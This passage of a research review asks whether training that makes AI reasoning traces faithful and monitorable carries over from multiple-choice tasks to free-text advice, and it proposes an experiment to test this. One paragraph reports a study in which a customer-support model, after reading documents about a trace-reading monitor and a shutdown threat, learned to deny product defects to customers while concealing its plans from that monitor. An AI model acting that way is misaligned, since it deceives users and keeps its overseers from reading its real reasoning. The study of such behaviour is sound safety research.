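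A reward's effect is sometimes clearer on new tasks than on the training task. Yu and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle, and both CRoS and an outcome reward alone reached 34.5% accuracy on new examples of those puzzles at the standard difficulty. On easier and harder versions, CRoS ranged from 5 points behind the outcome reward to 3.5 points ahead. On five other kinds of puzzle, CRoS led at every difficulty. When CIR, the truncation score, was added to the reward, accuracy on the training puzzles at the standard difficulty rose from 2.0% to 32.5%, almost as high as with CRoS, but accuracy on the other five kinds at that difficulty fell below its starting value.

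### Repeating the training on a new task

If researchers can train a model directly on giving advice, it matters less whether a model trained on other tasks can also give advice. Likelihood rewards are a good test of whether the same training method works on different kinds of task, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues used them on both short answers and long texts.

The log-probability reward made traces useful for short mathematics answers. After training, Llama's perplexity on the reference answers in one dataset was 2.21, compared with 2.63 for a model fine-tuned without traces. Qwen's was 1.55, compared with 1.99. On proofs and replies to instructions, the traces nearly disappeared and gave no advantage. Proofs are also mathematics, so the form of the answer probably matters more than the subject.

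The reward based on plain probability transferred even less well. It did well on short answers, but on replies to instructions it raised Llama's perplexity from 3.85 to 4.84, so the model predicted the reference texts worse than before training.

A reward may also work differently on tasks that exercise a skill than on tasks that test knowledge. Limpijankit and colleagues found that explanations predicted news summaries better than medical advice. Hase and Potts draw on that work to explain why CST with general changes did not help on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that they regard as mainly a test of knowledge.

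The paper's results fit this explanation only partly. Its four other question sets, on logic, ethics and law, were chosen because they depend more on reasoning, but CST made the traces more informative on only two of them. On MMLU, it was also harder to write changed questions whose answers surprised the simulator, the model that makes the predictions, so the simulator was already fairly accurate before training, which left less room for improvement. With planted cues, CST raised G-mean on MMLU by 35 points, so large gains are possible on a test of knowledge. Advice to a patient needs both medical knowledge and skill in weighing the details, so the distinction between knowledge and reasoning doesn't clearly predict how well CST would work there.

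Even a small change to the task can make a training method ineffective. CST brought little improvement on cues that argue against an option, even though the model performed perfectly on its training questions. The rewriting therefore seems to have worked, but the improvement did not generalize. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, blocking the gradients between answer and prompt made hints more visible in arithmetic traces. It had no comparable effect in code repair, where models still almost never mentioned that they were hard-coding the expected results.

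Experiments with the mutual information reward come closest to testing whether the same training recipe also works on free text. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, training separately on coding, customer support and harmful requests improved monitoring on all three, but the reasoning traces gained causal influence on the outcome only in coding and customer support.

A similar difference appears between science questions and ethical judgments. On science questions, training that started from the model with shortened traces raised the proportion of consequential spans (parts of a trace that noticeably affect the final answer) from 26.4% to between 30.7% and 32.5%. On ethical judgments, the proportion fell. The uncertainty ranges overlap in both cases, and the models differed in size, so this only hints that the reward works better where the trace already matters.

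### When the same score means something different

Wang and colleagues' activation-based detector shows how a transfer figure can mislead. They trained it on one of four question sets to recognize unfaithful traces, then applied it unchanged to the others. It retained 88–90% of the balanced accuracy it had when trained and tested on the same set.

That original accuracy averaged about 0.72 with Qwen's activations. Guessing scores 0.5, which is already 69% of the original accuracy. After transfer, the detector scored roughly 0.64, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. Retraining only the final classifier on the new questions brought accuracy back to 97–99% of the original. The words associated with faithful traces therefore seem to transfer well, but the classifier's weights for them do not.

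Transfer between models was harder. A classifier trained on Llama's activations and applied to Qwen's retained 81% or 89% of its performance, depending on how coarsely the researchers grouped the layers. Its balanced accuracy was only about 0.56 or 0.60, respectively.

Annotators labeled all four sets, so success on a new set shows only that the detector still agrees with those annotators when the subject changes. A stricter test would be to train the detector on these labels and test it on BonaFide, which counts a trace as faithful if it acknowledges a planted hint.

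How far a user can trust a detector's warnings also depends on the mix of traces. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 85% of faithful traces and 85% of unfaithful ones. In BonaFide, where 87.5% of traces are unfaithful, about 98% of the traces the detector flagged would be unfaithful. If 10% of a model's traces for medical advice were unfaithful, 39% of the flagged traces would be unfaithful and the rest would be false alarms. The detector's balanced accuracy is the same in both cases.

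Some measures also depend on how certain the model is. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* tests a measure that compares the model's answer with and without direct access to the prompt. During code repair, this score rose and fell with the model's certainty about its answer, so a change in the score didn't reliably indicate a change in reliance on the prompt. A gradient-based measure varied more smoothly. Models are likely to be less certain about the wording of advice than about a multiple-choice answer, so the first measure's scores would be hard to compare between those tasks.

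Hint disclosure has a related problem, because some replies to the patient would recommend acupuncture even without the friend's remark. If the remark raises the share of replies that recommend acupuncture from 30% to 60%, a perfectly faithful model would disclose the remark's influence in only about half of those replies. On an exam, a researcher can keep only the answers that a hint changed, so a 50% disclosure rate would mean that the model hid the hint's influence in half of them.

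### From fixed answers to free text

All the training and test tasks in the first table have fixed answers. The results show transfer between subjects, cues and kinds of puzzle, but not from choosing an option to writing a reply. CST's medical questions share a subject with the patient's message, and its forum posts describe the kind of personal conflict people seek advice about, but the model only had to pick one of two options.

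Xiong and colleagues found their largest early gain in monitorability when they trained models on instructions with strict constraints, which resemble writing tasks, and tested them mostly on exam questions. This is transfer from writing-like tasks to exam questions, rather than from exam questions to writing, and their reward covered only outcomes.

In the other result, from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a customer-support model learned from synthetic documents to hide its plans. The documents described a monitor that read reasoning traces, and a threat of shutdown if it found plans to conceal defects. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and nobody rewarded the model for hiding its plans. Yet when it replied to customers, the model kept denying defects while its traces revealed less about why. If concealment can carry over from documents to conversation, disclosure might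 also carry over between formats. This support is only indirect, because the model learned from documents rather than rewards.

One good reason to expect weaker transfer to free text is that the model may need its trace less. In the experiments with consequential spans, 29.0% of spans in GPT-OSS-120B's traces noticeably affected its answers to science questions, before any training to shorten or improve the traces. For ethical judgments by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the figure was 7.3%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but ethical judgments are closer to advice than science questions are. A reward can teach a model to use its trace on science questions without giving it any incentive to use one for advice it could write well without it.

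Longer outputs also contain more decisions. A trace for a two-option question has one choice to explain, while a reply to the patient might recommend a specialist, an allergy test, a saline rinse, rest and a follow-up visit. Each recommendation could have a different cause. If a trace has an 80% chance of describing each cause correctly, and these chances are independent, it has about a 33% chance of describing all five correctly. A model that has learned to disclose one influence at the end of its trace may leave the other four unexplained.

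Noisy judges make any transfer harder to detect. Suppose a judge decides whether each reply recommends acupuncture. The difference it measures between two sets of replies is

measured difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge's sensitivity is the share of real recommendations it recognizes, and its specificity is the share of other replies it correctly leaves out. A true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 18 if both are 95%, but as 10 if both are 75%. With the less accurate judge, the researcher needs roughly four times as many replies to detect the difference. A reward based on that judge is also noisier, so a recipe could fail on advice because of the judge's errors even if the model could have learned to disclose the influence.

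The reward could still transfer to long replies. A sentence such as "I am recommending this because your friend suggested it" fits a long reply as well as a multiple-choice answer, and CST transferred well to new subjects and cues. Transfer will probably be better for disclosures of a single obvious influence than for explanations of how the model weighed the patient's symptoms.

### Testing both formats on the same cases

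A fair experiment would keep the subject the same and change only the format. A researcher could collect 100 medical cases in which someone has suggested a treatment, like the patient whose friend recommends acupuncture, and write each one as a choice between two treatments, a request for a one-sentence recommendation, and a request for full advice. The training data would come from separate cases.

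The researcher would then use CST to train one copy of a model on the choices, another on full advice, and a third on both. The researcher would also train a fourth copy on the choices without rewarding disclosure, to show how much of the improvement came from additional training alone. Testing every copy on every format would show whether improvement transfers from choices to advice and from advice to choices.

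For each test case, the researcher would sample 30 outputs with the friend's suggestion and 30 without it, and record how often the suggested treatment appeared in each set. A monitor would read the original case and output, and predict how often the treatment would appear without the suggestion. It would predict once before reading the trace and again after. The reduction in its squared error would show how much the trace helped. Because the monitor predicts a rate, nobody has to decide whether the suggestion caused a particular reply.

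To compare scores across formats, the researcher would also test the monitor on traces with an added sentence stating the suggestion's measured effect. The monitor's improvement with these traces would give a practical ceiling for each format, and the researcher could then report each model's score as a share of that ceiling. If even these traces didn't help the monitor when the output was full advice, the measurement would be at fault, and a low score would not be evidence against the reward.

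With a usable ceiling, the results on full advice would separate model transfer from recipe transfer:

| After training on choices | After training on full advice | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Traces improve | Traces improve | The trained model and the recipe both transfer |
| No improvement | Traces improve | The recipe transfers, but researchers need to train on advice |
| Traces improve | No improvement | Disclosure transfers, but the reward is too noisy to teach it on advice |
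| No improvement | No improvement | Neither transfers |

The third outcome is plausible because two-option questions allow a clear reward. A model might more easily learn to disclose what influenced its answers on these questions, and then do the same when it gives advice. If so, developers could train on closed questions even when they care mainly about open-ended ones.

The test would require 18,000 outputs for each model, or 90,000 for the four trained copies and the original. That is twice as many samples as Hao and colleagues used for Thought Injection, but two thirds of the outputs would be very short. The one-sentence recommendations would help explain a failure. If a model trained on choices left out the friend's influence even in a single sentence, the length of full advice could not be the main reason for the failure.
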